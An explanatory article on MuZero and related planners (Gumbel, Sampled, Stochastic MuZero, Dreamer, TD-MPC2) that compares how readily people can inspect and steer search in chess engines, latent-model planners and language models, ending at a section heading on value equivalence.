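# MuZero and planning in learned latent models: an intermediate case between game engines and language models

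## What game engines, MuZero and language models each leave open to inspection

MuZero is a computer program from the AI company DeepMind that learns to play board games and video games and looks ahead before it acts. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes it as combining a search procedure written in ordinary program code with a neural network that learns from play how the game works.

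Explicit search is a procedure, written in program code, that tries out action sequences and compares their predicted results before acting. Chess engines have searched this way for decades over chess positions, which anyone who knows the game can inspect. MuZero instead searches over latent states, the vectors of numbers its network uses to represent situations. MuZero's designers assigned no meaning to those numbers. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, have no search procedure in their code, so any planning they do happens inside the network or in the text they generate. MuZero falls between chess engines and language models, which makes it a good test of the idea that a system that plans by explicit search is easier for people to oversee.

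### One move of chess

Suppose both players in a chess game have advanced their king's pawn two squares and it is White's turn. The program playing White is the *agent*. The position on the board, together with details such as the right to castle, is the *state*. White has 29 legal moves, and each of them is an *action*. After the agent acts, the environment moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, a number that scores what just happened. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes this loop as the standard framework for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. In chess, the reward is zero until the game ends, when it is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. In an Atari video game, the agent receives points throughout the game.

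Two further quantities guide the choice among the 29 moves. A *policy* gives each action a probability. Julian Schrittwieser, MuZero's lead author, compares it in *MuZero Intuition* (2020) to a human player's first guess after a quick glance at the game. The *value* of a state is the predicted sum of future rewards from there, which in chess is the expected result. A program could play using either quantity alone, by always taking the move with the highest probability or always moving to the position with the highest value. Schrittwieser remarks that the policy alone already makes a very decent player.

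To do better, the program needs a *model of the environment*, which gives the next state and reward for any action it might take. The rules of chess are an exact model of everything except the opponent's choice of move. With a model, the program can *search* without changing the real board. It puts the knight on f3 in its working memory, generates Black's replies and then its own answers, and stops at some point to look up the value of the positions it has reached. It then carries those values back to the 29 candidate moves and picks one.

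### Four systems, part by part

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) briefly describes how a classical chess engine works, using the version of Stockfish that won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship as its example. Stockfish evaluates a position *s* by a weighted sum of features, *v*(*s*) = *w*₁*φ*₁(*s*) + *w*₂*φ*₂(*s*) + …, where each *φ* measures something chess players have a word for, such as material, mobility, pawn structure, king safety or the bishop pair. Programmers set the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. The sum is reliable only in quiet positions, so a small extra search first plays out any pending captures and checks. The main search, called alpha-beta, assumes the best play by both sides and cuts off any line that is provably worse than one already found. This version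 of Stockfish searched about 70 million positions a second. It also had a book of openings and a table of perfect play for endings with six or, in some cases, seven pieces.

That type of engine is now historical. Even Stockfish, the standard example of a readable program, has replaced its readable evaluation with a small neural network called NNUE, as Stockfish's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains. Its position representation and search are still in plain code.

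AlphaZero, which Silver and colleagues introduced in the same paper, had already gone further by using one neural network that takes the board position, returns a policy and a value, and learns both entirely from games against itself. One practical reason to learn this knowledge instead of writing it down was that, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody managed to find successful heuristics for Go by hand. Besides the rules, AlphaZero's designers supplied little more than the grid layout of the inputs and outputs, the typical number of legal moves and a maximum game length. The search is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree one path at a time, visits promising actions more often and averages the values found below them. AlphaZero examined 80 thousand positions a second, roughly a thousandth as many as Stockfish, and lost none of their 100 games. Although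 an observer can no longer see how much of a score comes from king safety, because the network contains no such term, they can still set up the position that received the score.

AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to produce the next position, list the legal moves and recognise when the game is over. In MuZero, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced all three uses with learned functions. A representation function encodes the observation, such as an image of the board, as a latent state. A dynamics function takes a latent state and an action and returns the next latent state and a reward. A prediction function gives a policy and a value. MuZero consults the real list of legal moves only for the current position on the board. Deeper in the tree, it relies on the network having learned to give low probability to moves that never occur in play. The search may also continue past checkmate,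 where the network has been trained to keep predicting the same value. The latent state itself has "no semantics of environment state attached to it". MuZero nevertheless matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, and in 2019 it set a new record on a suite of 57 Atari games, for which AlphaZero's method was not designed because it needs exact rules.

A language model has no board or rulebook. Developers train a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text, and then usually train it further on ratings of its answers. Oh distinguishes explicit world models, which have a separate function for how the environment changes, from implicit ones, which contain predictive regularities without such a function. An engineer can call MuZero's dynamics function with any state and action they choose. A language model has no component with that function, however much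 it may have learned about how the world changes. Developers can build a search around the model, for instance by generating many candidate answers and scoring them, but that search is an addition to the model.

| Part | Classical engine | AlphaZero | MuZero | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Written | Written | Learned, except for the legal moves in the actual position | Learned, with no separate component |
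| State | Written: a board position | Written: a board position | Learned: a latent state | The text so far, plus learned internal activations |
| Evaluation | Written features with tuned weights | Learned policy and value | Learned policy, value and reward | Learned next-token probabilities; usually no separate value |
| Search procedure | Written: alpha-beta | Written: MCTS | Written: MCTS | None, unless a developer adds one |
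| Goal | Written: the result of the game, approximated by the evaluation | Written: the result of the game, approximated by the learned value | Rewards from the environment in training; learned predictions of them during search | Set indirectly, by training data and ratings |

AlphaZero and MuZero are equally open to inspection in their search procedure, but they differ in almost everything the procedure works on. A programmer who knew AlphaZero's search code would find most of MuZero's familiar, but would have trouble reading a node of MuZero's search tree, because it holds a learned hidden state instead of a board position.

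### Direct and amortised optimisation

The table sorts parts by who or what produced them, but systems also differ in when they do the work of finding a good action. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, by Beren Millidge, describes this difference using a distinction borrowed from Bayesian statistics. Let *J*(*s*, *a*) measure how well action *a* turns out in situation *s*. Given *s*, a direct optimiser searches for the action that makes *J*(*s*, *a*) largest. Millidge's classic example is MCTS, which builds a new tree for each move. An amortised optimiser uses a function *f* that was fitted earlier to a large collection of situations paired with good solutions, and given *s* it returns *f*(*s*). The term comes from accounting, where amortising a cost means spreading it over time. Here, training takes a lot of computation, but that computation is spread over all the later answers,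 each of which takes little. Almost all of current machine learning is amortised in this sense.

Given unlimited computation, the direct optimiser finds the best action, but the amortised one learns the best possible summary of its training data, which does not give the best action if the data never contained it.

MuZero uses both. Its policy prior, the network's action probabilities before any search, steers the tree towards a few moves, and its value estimate replaces playing each line to the end. Millidge describes the same arrangement in AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor at Go, and in EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero that learns from less data. Training also adjusts the policy to match the results of earlier searches, so over time the network learns to produce in one pass actions that would otherwise require search, which is amortised planning. Schrittwieser and colleagues tested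 how far this had gone by reducing the search. On Atari, a trained MuZero still played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy with no lookahead, and more search brought modest gains that levelled off at around 100 simulations. In Go, longer searches continued to help. This matters to an overseer because in the Atari games training has settled much of the choice before the tree exists, and the tree doesn't record how.

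Millidge thinks an amortised optimiser is likely to be much safer than a direct one, because it tends to stay near the behaviour in its training data. A direct optimiser with enough computation can depart arbitrarily far from anything it did before. A system that searches explicitly may therefore be less predictable, even though its procedure is easier to inspect.

Readers of *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortized Optimization* on LessWrong disputed part of this. One replied that the space of feed-forward networks is very large and that nobody knows enough to rule out a direct optimiser within it. Another answered that a network can look goal-directed because it has stored good heuristics, without doing any search. Millidge had allowed for hidden optimisers but judged that powerful ones are hard to build in a forward pass of fixed length without branching. For language models, only experiments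 on particular networks can settle the dispute. It weakens the distinction between direct and amortised optimisation less for MuZero, because the search is run by identifiable lines of code, although what the network computes when that code calls it is as open a question as for any other network.

The same commenters illustrated the distinction for language models with a reward model, a network that scores answers. A developer can use it to train the language model until it tends to produce high-scoring answers at the first attempt, which is amortised optimisation. Or the developer can leave the language model unchanged, generate many answers to each question and keep the best, which is direct optimisation and takes more computation each time. Only the direct method produces a list of rejected alternatives that somebody could read. Millidge also counts step-by-step reasoning in text as a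 very basic form of direct optimisation.

### What a written search lets an overseer do

An oversight benefit is something a human overseer can do because the search is explicit. The five considered here are reading the options considered, including those rejected, predicting the next actions, forbidding some of them, limiting the search, and changing the goal. Chess players routinely do all five, mostly through text commands that pass between an engine and the program displaying the board. The specification for these commands, *The UCI protocol as publicised by Stefan-Meyer Kahlen (ShredderChess)*, includes a sample session that starts from the position above, with both king's pawns advanced.

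People can inspect a game engine's search by reading its output. At a depth of three half-moves, the sample engine prints a score of 20 centipawns, a fifth of a pawn in White's favour, and the line behind that score: bishop to c4, knight to f6, knight to c3. Anyone with a chess set can play through the line and disagree with it. This output is a summary, since no person could read 70 million positions a second. Engines can report several best lines at once, but Stockfish's developers advise leaving the setting at one, because computing the other lines takes resources away from finding the best move.

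The same line also predicts the engine's later moves. If Black does bring the knight to f6, the overseer can expect White to bring a knight to c3. When the engine outputs its move, it may also output a likely reply, so that it can start calculating from there while the opponent thinks. These predictions can change, because the engine searches again every turn and a deeper search may give a different result from a shallow one. In the sample session, the early lines start with a bishop move, but the engine ends up playing the knight to f3.

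To forbid a move, the user sends a list of the moves that the engine may consider, and the search leaves out the rest. H. G. Muller pointed out in *Chess protocols and moves to avoid starting to search?* that many engines never implemented this command. It also restricts only the move about to be played. To rule out a kind of position anywhere in the search tree, such as any in which White has lost the queen, a programmer would have to add a test to the search code. This would take only a few lines, because the code has access to the board at each node.

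The user can limit a game engine's search by depth, number of positions or time, and can send a stop command at any moment. The engine must be able to receive this command even while calculating. There is also a standard option for limiting an engine to a chosen playing strength.

Changes to an engine's goal range from small adjustments to a different game. The protocol's example of an engine option is a playing style that can be set to solid, normal or risky, and in a classical engine a programmer could also edit the weight on any feature. The official Stockfish plays only standard chess and versions with shuffled starting positions, but its developers point to modified copies, notably Fairy-Stockfish, that play other variants. In antichess, for example, the aim is to lose all one's pieces. A programmer can rewrite the few lines that decide who has won, and the search will then look for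 moves that lead to the new result, but the programmer must also fix the evaluation, which still counts extra pieces as good. Oh expects that once an agent has learned how its environment behaves, a designer can similarly give it a new reward function without teaching it the environment again. This works only if the model has kept the information the new reward depends on.

All of these chess examples depend on the engine searching the same positions a person sees on the board. MuZero keeps the tree, the names of the moves and the count of visits to each, but replaces each position with a vector of numbers. Which of the five benefits remain when nobody can read the states being searched?

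## How MuZero searches, and how later systems changed the search

Which of these benefits MuZero keeps depends first on what its search code stores while it runs, since a person can print anything it stores. MuZero builds a new tree for every decision, so one move illustrates the whole procedure. Schrittwieser and colleagues describe it in the appendices to their 2019 paper.

### One decision, step by step

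MuZero begins a search by using its representation function to encode its observations as a latent state, which becomes the root of the search tree. In chess, the function receives the last 100 board positions, because the network needs that much history to predict draws correctly, and returns 8 × 8 × 256 numbers. The 8 × 8 grid matches the squares of a chessboard, but the 256 numbers in each cell don't have to represent the piece on that square. In an Atari game, the function receives the last 32 screen images and the 32 actions that led to them, which total more than a million numbers, and returns 6 × 6 × 256, or 9,216.

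The search then runs a fixed number of simulations, 800 per move in the board games and 50 in Atari. Each simulation starts at the root and follows branches that are already in the tree until it reaches an action it has not yet tried. At every node along the way, the code picks the action *a* with the highest score:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* · *P*(*s*, *a*) · √(Σ*N*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*))

*Q* is the average value found so far below the action, and *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of times the search has tried it. Σ*N* is the total number of visits to all actions at that node, and *P* is the policy prior. The second part of the score is an exploration bonus, which is larger for actions with a higher prior and shrinks as an action is visited more. The factor *c* sets the weight of the bonus. In the paper, *c* is 1.25 plus a logarithmic term that grows so slowly with the number of visits that *c* is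 only about 1.29 after 800 simulations.

Take a node with two actions, A and B. The search has tried A six times and B three times, so √(Σ*N*) = √9 = 3. The average value is 0.50 for A and 0.60 for B. The next choice then depends on the policy prior:

| Prior for A and B | Score of A | Score of B | Tried next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.50 + 1.25 × 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.875 | 0.60 + 1.25 × 0.3 × 3/4 = 0.881 | B |
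| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.50 + 1.25 × 0.9 × 3/7 = 0.982 | 0.60 + 1.25 × 0.1 × 3/4 = 0.694 | A |

Because A has the stronger prior, the search returns to it even though B has the higher average value so far. If the two averages didn't change, the search would try A another 15 times before trying B a fourth time. The prior, which is estimated before any lookahead, can therefore determine which moves get most of the search.

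The two parts of the score are comparable only if the averages lie between 0 and 1, as they do in this example. Atari scores have no such limits, so MuZero rescales each *Q* using the lowest and highest values in the tree so far. A gap of 100 points between two actions may therefore matter a lot in one search and very little in another, depending on the range of values each search has found.

Suppose the prior is 0.7 and 0.3, so the search follows B and continues below it until it reaches an untried action. The networks run only at this point. The dynamics function produces the new latent state and its predicted reward, and the prediction function produces a policy and a value for that state. The code adds the new node to the tree and stores the policy as the prior for its actions. Each simulation calls the two functions at most once, and the rest is arithmetic and table lookups. The programmers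 also chose how to encode an action for the dynamics function. In Go, for instance, the action is a board of zeros with a single 1 where the stone goes. A person can therefore read the action given to the dynamics function at each step, but not the latent state it produces.

Next, the search carries the value of the new leaf back to the root. Older forms of MCTS judged a leaf by playing random moves from it, whereas MuZero uses its learned value, as He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, explain. For a path with predicted rewards *r*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*ₗ and leaf value *v*, the estimate at the root is

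*G* = *r*₁ + *γr*₂ + … + *γ*ˡ⁻¹*r*ₗ + *γ*ˡ*v*

The discount *γ* makes later rewards count for less. In Atari it is 0.997, so two steps with predicted rewards of 0 and 2, followed by a leaf worth 10, give an estimate of 0 + 0.997 × 2 + 0.997² × 10, or about 11.93. Board games have no rewards along the way and no discount, so the estimate depends only on the leaf value. The search averages the estimate into the *Q* of each action on the path and adds one to that action's visit count. If the new leaf below B is worth 0.20, the average for B falls to (3 × 0.60 + 0.20) / 4 = 0.50. The scores become 0.895 for A and 0.737 for B, and the next simulation goes to A.

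After the last simulation, MuZero picks its real move using the visit counts at the root rather than the averages. The probability of each move is proportional to *N*^(1/*T*), where *N* is the move's visit count and the temperature *T* controls how random the choice is. With six visits to A and three to B, MuZero would play A with probability 0.67 at *T* = 1 and 0.94 at *T* = 0.25. Schrittwieser and colleagues lowered *T* from 1 to 0.25 over the course of Atari training.

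Visit counts are steadier than average values, because one leaf whose value is overestimated can raise the average of a move that the search has hardly tried. But the counts also depend on the policy prior. An analysis by Jean-Bastien Grill and others found that they approximately solve the problem of getting a high value while staying close to that prior. MuZero can therefore visit one move far more than the others even when the search has found it worse, as in the second row of the table.

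### What the search leaves on record

For every branch of the tree, the code stores the visit count, average value, prior, predicted reward and next latent state. An overseer can use the first four to print much of what a chess engine prints, namely the line that the search visited most, its expected result, and the same for each alternative. They can also compare the prior with the final visit counts to see where the search departed from the network's first guess. A conventional engine has no such prior to compare.

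The record also includes the latent states, but nobody can read them. In chess, an overseer can play the line on a real board and look at the actual position, which may differ from what the latent state represents. The same method works for Atari with a copy of the game. The method fails where nobody has the rules or a simulator, which is the situation MuZero was meant for.

Replaying a line also exposes a kind of error that AlphaZero's tree can't contain. Below the root, MuZero's search relies only on what the network learned in training to avoid illegal moves and to keep predictions steady after a game ends. Its list of possible chess moves includes illegal ones, even moves whose target square is off the board. A printed line could therefore contain an illegal move, or several moves after checkmate, with values that look like any others. An overseer with a rule checker could count how often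 this happens, which would be an easy test of the learned model in any domain with known rules.

MuZero played Go slightly better than AlphaZero, although it used a smaller network for each position (16 blocks of layers instead of 20). Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that MuZero may store the results of earlier computation in the tree, so that each further call of the dynamics function adds to the analysis of the position. They didn't test this. If they are right, a latent state three moves deep holds conclusions about the game as well as the situation on the board, and the record of counts and values omits part of the reasoning, which passes from node to node in the latent states.

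### The results of 2019

Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a separate MuZero for each of Go, chess and shogi, using 1,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate games and 16 more to learn from them. With both systems running 800 simulations per move, MuZero was slightly stronger than AlphaZero in Go and equally strong in chess and shogi.

Researchers usually report Atari scores on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 100. MuZero's median over the 57 games was 2,041 and its mean was 4,999. The previous record holder, R2D2, which learns without a model of the environment, had reached 1,921 and 4,025. MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 of the games and used about half as much play, 20 billion frames against 37.5 billion. A second version of MuZero re-ran the search on stored games with newer networks to learn more from each one. It reached a median of 731 from 200 million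 frames.

Despite these averages, MuZero failed completely at some games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it scored 0 points, compared with 4,753 for the human tester. In *Pitfall* it scored 0 against 6,464, and in *Venture* 0.4 against 1,188. All three games are known for rarely awarding points. If the agent has never come across a reward, a search that compares predicted rewards has nothing to compare, however many simulations it runs.

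### Gumbel MuZero: searching with very few simulations

The selection rule works well when there are many simulations for each possible action. On a full-size Go board there are 362 actions, including the pass, and a short search can't try them all. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example of how a short search can make play worse. Three actions have true values of 0, 0 and 1, and the policy prior gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A program that draws its move from the prior scores 0.2 on average. A program that spends two simulations on the two most probable actions and plays the better one scores 0, because it never tries the third. During training, MuZero adds random noise to the prior at the root so that the search is more likely to try unlikely moves, but the noise can also make a good prior worse.

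Danihelka and colleagues replaced this with a method that can't do worse than the prior on average, provided that the search evaluates actions correctly. It works on the logits, the unnormalised scores from which the network computes its probabilities. To each logit the code adds a random number *g*(*a*) drawn from the Gumbel distribution, and it keeps the few actions with the highest totals. The Gumbel distribution is useful here because the action with the highest total is an exact random draw from the policy prior. The search then estimates a value *q*(*a*) for each candidate and plays the one with the highest

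*g*(*a*) + logit(*a*) + *σ*(*q*(*a*))

where *σ* is any increasing function. Without the last term, the winner would be a fair draw from the prior. Adding the last term can only change the winner to a candidate with a higher value, so the average can't fall. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) spells out the condition as reliable value estimates and correct backups. In MuZero both depend on the learned model, so the guarantee is only as good as the model is.

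Gumbel MuZero also divides its simulations among moves differently. MuZero's selection rule comes from problems in which the result of every trial counts, so it limits trials of poor options. In a search, only the final move matters. Gumbel MuZero therefore uses Sequential Halving at the root, which splits the simulations into rounds and drops the worse half of the candidate moves after each round. With 200 simulations and 16 candidates, there are four rounds of 50. Each candidate gets about 3 visits in the first round, the remaining 8 get about 6 each in the second, the remaining 4 get about 12 each in the third, and the last 2 get 25 each in the fourth.

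The last two candidates end up with the same number of visits, so an overseer can't tell from the visit counts which move the program prefers. The counts show only the round in which a candidate was eliminated. To reconstruct the choice, the overseer needs the random numbers, the logits and the values, all of which the code can save. The values also gain weight relative to the logits as the search proceeds. In Go, Danihelka and colleagues multiply each value by 50 plus the highest visit count. Once the most-visited candidate has 50 visits, an advantage of 0.05 in value is therefore enough to outweigh a prior that favours the other move by almost 150 to 1. In test games of Go, they set the random numbers to zero, which makes the choice repeatable.

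On a 9 × 9 Go board, MuZero failed to learn when it trained with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with 2. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, MuZero failed to learn with 4 or fewer, while Gumbel MuZero learned with 2. On the full-size Go board with 400 simulations, Gumbel MuZero performed at least as well as MuZero. But a smaller search gives an overseer less to inspect. A search with two simulations records evaluations of only two actions, and the rest of the decision comes from the prior, which gives no alternatives or reasons.

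### Sampled MuZero: too many actions to list

Some problems have more actions than a search tree can list. For one simulated humanoid used to test control methods, each action is a list of 56 numbers, and there are infinitely many such lists. In *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces*, Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2021) had MuZero sample a small number *K* of actions, normally from the policy prior, whenever it adds a node, and consider only those actions there. The selection rule needs a correction because the prior has already influenced which actions were sampled and would otherwise count twice. If the actions are drawn from the unchanged prior, the correction cancels the prior out of the rule, and each action's weight depends only on how often it was drawn.

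The tree needed surprisingly few actions. In Go, sampling 50 of the 362 actions came close to the strength of the full search. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, sampling 3 of 18 worked nearly as well as using all of them, but 2 were not enough. Each of these tests was a single training run. On the 56-dimensional humanoid, Hubert and colleagues beat earlier published results with less than a tenth of the training experience.

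In Sampled MuZero, an overseer can still read the actions, counts and values in the tree, but an action may be missing because it wasn't sampled. In MuZero, every legal move at the root has an entry, even if it has no visits, so an overseer can see whether the search passed over a move and what prior it had. For someone investigating why a robot didn't stop, finding that the search tried stopping and gave it a low value is very different from finding that stopping wasn't in the sample, because only the first shows how the system judged that option. The actions are also harder to understand, since a set of 56 joint commands doesn't have a short name the way a chess move does.

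### Stochastic MuZero: dice and other chance events

MuZero's dynamics function returns exactly one next state for each action. That suits chess but not backgammon, where the dice are rolled between one player's move and the next. Stochastic MuZero, introduced in 2022 in *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*, splits each step in two. It first uses the state and the action to predict an *afterstate*, the situation after the move but before the dice roll. It then uses the afterstate and a chance outcome to predict the next state.

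The tree also gains a second type of node, the chance node. According to the technology site Synced (2022), each chance node represents a latent afterstate, and when a simulation passes through it, the code draws an outcome from a learned probability distribution. The method matched or exceeded the best earlier results in backgammon and in 2048, a puzzle game in which new tiles appear at random, and it played Go as well as ordinary MuZero.

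Unlike MuZero's record, this one contains the probabilities that the model assigns to chance events, so an overseer can check whether the model predicts one outcome or many. In Go, which has no chance events, the learned distribution correctly shrinks to a single outcome. But the outcomes are unlabeled codes that the network learned during training. To find out which code corresponds to a double six, an overseer would have to match codes against real rolls of the dice. Some of the steps between states are therefore unreadable, whereas in MuZero's record only the states were.

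### Optimising whole sequences instead of growing a tree

TD-MPC2, which Nicklas Hansen and colleagues published in 2024 for simulated robots, also searches with a learned latent model but doesn't build a tree. It is one of a family of planners that optimise whole sequences of actions. *LaLa-World* (Song, Gu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a standard technique, the cross-entropy method. The planner samples many candidate sequences from a probability distribution, uses the model to predict the result of each, and scores the results. It then shifts the distribution towards the best-scoring sequences and samples again. After several rounds it carries out the first part of the best sequence and, in tasks that require it, observes the result and replans.

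The planners differ in what they score. TD-MPC2 adds up predicted rewards and a learned value for the final state. LaLa-World uses no rewards. The user supplies a picture of the desired outcome, the encoder turns it into a latent state, and the planner looks for the action sequence whose predicted final state is closest to it. On five simulated tasks, LaLa-World succeeded 72.1% of the time on average, compared with 64.6% for the best earlier latent planner, which needed a separate model for each domain. TD-MPC2 scored 17.7% in the same comparison, but Song and colleagues had retrained its model without the rewards it normally learns from, so this result is weak evidence of how well TD-MPC2 works as designed.

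An overseer can get every candidate sequence and its score from a planner like this. The winning sequence is a plan for the next several steps, which is easier to read than a tree. In LaLa-World the plan is even in English, because Song and colleagues built the part that predicts future states on a small language model, so that actions can be written as instructions such as "move 2 left and 4 up". The predicted states are still vectors, and the record has no branches. The optimised sequence shows only what the program would do if everything went as predicted, whereas a tree shows what it would do after each of several replies by an opponent.

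### Dreamer and Muesli: no search when acting

Dreamer, a family of agents from the same period as MuZero, has a learned latent model but uses it only in training. Its rollouts follow the general pattern that Oh describes. Starting from an encoded observation, the policy picks an action and the dynamics model produces the next latent state, and this repeats for a number of steps without interacting with the real environment. According to He and colleagues, Dreamer uses this synthetic experience only to compute its policy. When the agent acts, the policy produces an action directly, so Dreamer's planning is amortised in the sense used earlier.

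When Dreamer chooses an action, an overseer can read only the probabilities of the possible actions. A developer could save the imagined rollouts from training, but those show what shaped the policy in general and aren't a list of options the agent weighed before a particular action. Dreamer does have the advantage of a decoder, trained to reconstruct observations from the latent state, that can turn imagined states into pictures.

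*Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021), a close relative of MuZero, dropped the search as well. It kept a learned model as an extra training objective but let the policy network act on its own. Muesli matched MuZero's Atari results at about the speed of agents that have no model. Together with MuZero's own good results at a single simulation, this suggests that, in these games at least, the search matters more during training than during play. A developer who wants an Atari player that is faster and uses less computation therefore has good reason to remove the search, which also removes the readable record it produces.

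### Use outside games

The best-known practical use of MuZero is in video compression. He and colleagues list video compression among the real-world applications of deep reinforcement learning, alongside chip design, inventory management and the control of plasma in fusion experiments. They are referring to *MuZero with Self-Competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, a 2022 paper by Amol Mandhane and others that is listed in *‘MuZero’ directory*, a bibliography on gwern.net. VP9 is a widely used video format, and rate control means deciding how many bits to use for each frame. If the encoder uses too many on a quiet scene, too few remain for a fast one later, so planning ahead helps. This use is also easy to oversee, because a video engineer can understand the actions, and anyone can measure the size and quality of the finished file without knowing what the latent states mean.

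Robots are a harder case. Hubert and colleagues tested Sampled MuZero on the Real-World RL Suite, a benchmark that, despite its name, uses simulated tasks, with complications such as delays and missing information. They report that it significantly outperformed the other methods at all three levels of difficulty, but their table supports this only for the easy and medium levels. At the hard level, Sampled MuZero was slightly behind the best alternative on two of the four tasks, and its score on the humanoid fell from 289 at the easy level to 1.

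Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly reuses parts of MuZero's search for new purposes. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* combines the two changes described above by drawing a small set of continuous actions and then running the Gumbel search on them. *When Diffusion Breaks Constraints* (2025) uses the Gumbel search to train a system that generates output step by step under constraints. *Twice Sequential Monte Carlo for Tree Search* (2025) works on an alternative to MCTS that samples a population of trajectories from the current situation and reweights them towards the better ones. Someone overseeing such a planner could read a weighted list of possible futures. The list would name every action, though each state would still be a vector if the model is latent, like MuZero's.

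## What training requires the latent state to contain

Whether a person could read the vectors in MuZero's search tree depends on what information they hold, which depends on training. During training, an optimiser adjusts the network's weights to reduce a *loss*, a formula that measures how far the network's outputs are from their targets. MuZero's designers specified no format for the latent states, and the network may keep or drop any detail of the situation that makes no difference to the loss.

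### The loss, term by term

Each training example is a stretch of a stored game. The representation function encodes the observations up to some moment as a latent state. The dynamics function then advances that state *K* times, using the actions the agent really took, and the prediction function gives a policy and a value at each step. Schrittwieser and colleagues used *K* = 5. The loss adds up the errors for *k* = 0 to *K*:

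*L* = Σₖ [ *ℓ*ʳ(*u*ₖ, *r*ₖ) + *ℓ*ᵛ(*z*ₖ, *v*ₖ) + *ℓ*ᵖ(*π*ₖ, *p*ₖ) ] + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The reward term *ℓ*ʳ compares the predicted reward *r*ₖ with the reward *u*ₖ that the environment gave at that step.

The value term *ℓ*ᵛ compares the predicted value *v*ₖ with a target *z*ₖ. In board games the target is the final result, so if White won and the network had predicted 0.7, the term adds (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. In Atari the target is the discounted sum of the next few real rewards and the value that a search estimated for the state after them.

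The policy term *ℓ*ᵖ compares the predicted policy *p*ₖ with *π*ₖ, the share of visits each action received when MuZero searched at that point in the game. This term produces the amortised planning described earlier.

The last term penalises large weights *θ* and has nothing to do with any particular game.

No term in the loss compares a latent state with an observation. The network receives observations only at *k* = 0. Later screens influence the loss indirectly, through the searches that started from them, but the network never has to predict them. Schrittwieser and colleagues presented this as an advantage because it greatly reduces what the model must keep track of. The agent can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics" that make its planning most accurate.

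The training targets constrain the latent state only loosely. In an Atari game with 18 actions, each step supplies about 20 target numbers (a probability for each action, a value and a reward). The latent state has 9,216 numbers, and a single screen image of 96 × 96 pixels in three colours has 27,648.

### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what a model does have to get right if its only use is to compute values. Their theory rests on a calculation that many planning methods repeat, the Bellman update. It takes a policy *π* and a function *v* that assigns a number to every state. For each state *s*, it averages the next reward plus the discounted number of the next state *s*′:

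*T*[*π*, *v*](*s*) = average of *r* + *γ* · *v*(*s*′)

Let *M*[*π*, *v*] be the same calculation with the model's rewards and next states in place of the real ones. The model is *value equivalent* to the environment, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions, if

*M*[*π*, *v*] = *T*[*π*, *v*]

for every policy and every function in those sets. The definition compares averages computed from the next states and never the next states themselves, so a model can predict the wrong state and still pass.

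Suppose an action brings no reward and leads to state X or state Y with equal probability. Under policy A, X is worth 4 and Y is worth 6, so the action is worth 5 if we ignore the discount. A model that always predicts a different state Z, also worth 5 under A, gives the right value for the action even though the action never leads to Z. But if the model must also be right for policy B, under which X, Y and Z are worth 0, 2 and 3, it fails, because its value for the action is 3 instead of 1. Each added policy can rule out more models.

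Grimm and colleagues put a limit on how much freedom remains. With |*S*| states, |*A*| actions and known rewards, a model has (|*S*| − 1)|*S*||*A*| free numbers, which are its transition probabilities. Suppose it must be value equivalent for *m* policies and *k* functions, all independent in the sense that none is a combination of the others. The set of permitted models then has at most

|*S*| · (|*S*||*A*| − *mk*)

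dimensions. With 10 states and 4 actions, a model starts with 360 free numbers. If it must be right for ten independent functions, at most 300 dimensions remain with one policy, 200 with two, 100 with three and none with four. At that point only the exact model is left.

An exact model passes every such test for any choice of policies and functions, so value equivalence never excludes a model for being too detailed. Value equivalence helps most when a model is too small to represent everything. Grimm and colleagues compared value-equivalent training with the usual method, which maximizes the probability a model assigns to the observed transitions. They trained models of limited capacity on data from random play in two small grid games and a task of balancing a pole on a cart. The value-equivalent models generally led to better policies, especially when capacity was most limited.

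If the two sets contain every policy and every function, however, the model has to be exact and can no longer ignore anything. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, avoided this by considering only functions that are the true values of some policy. Let *V*(*π*, *s*) be the value of following policy *π* from state *s* in the environment, and *V*ₘ(*π*, *s*) its value in the model. The model is *proper value equivalent* for a set of policies if

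*V*ₘ(*π*, *s*) = *V*(*π*, *s*)

for every policy in the set and every state. Many different models can satisfy this even when the set contains all policies, and a policy that is optimal in any one of them is also optimal in the environment. It is enough to include the deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. Leaving out even one of those can break the guarantee, because it may be the only optimal policy.

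A proper value equivalent model can still predict impossible moves. Grimm and colleagues sampled paths from a model that was proper value equivalent for all policies in a grid of four rooms where diagonal moves are impossible. Many of the steps were diagonal, but the errors balanced out, so every policy still had its correct value. An overseer who could read the states in such a model would see an optimal plan pass through a sequence of positions that could never occur.

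### What MuZero's loss guarantees

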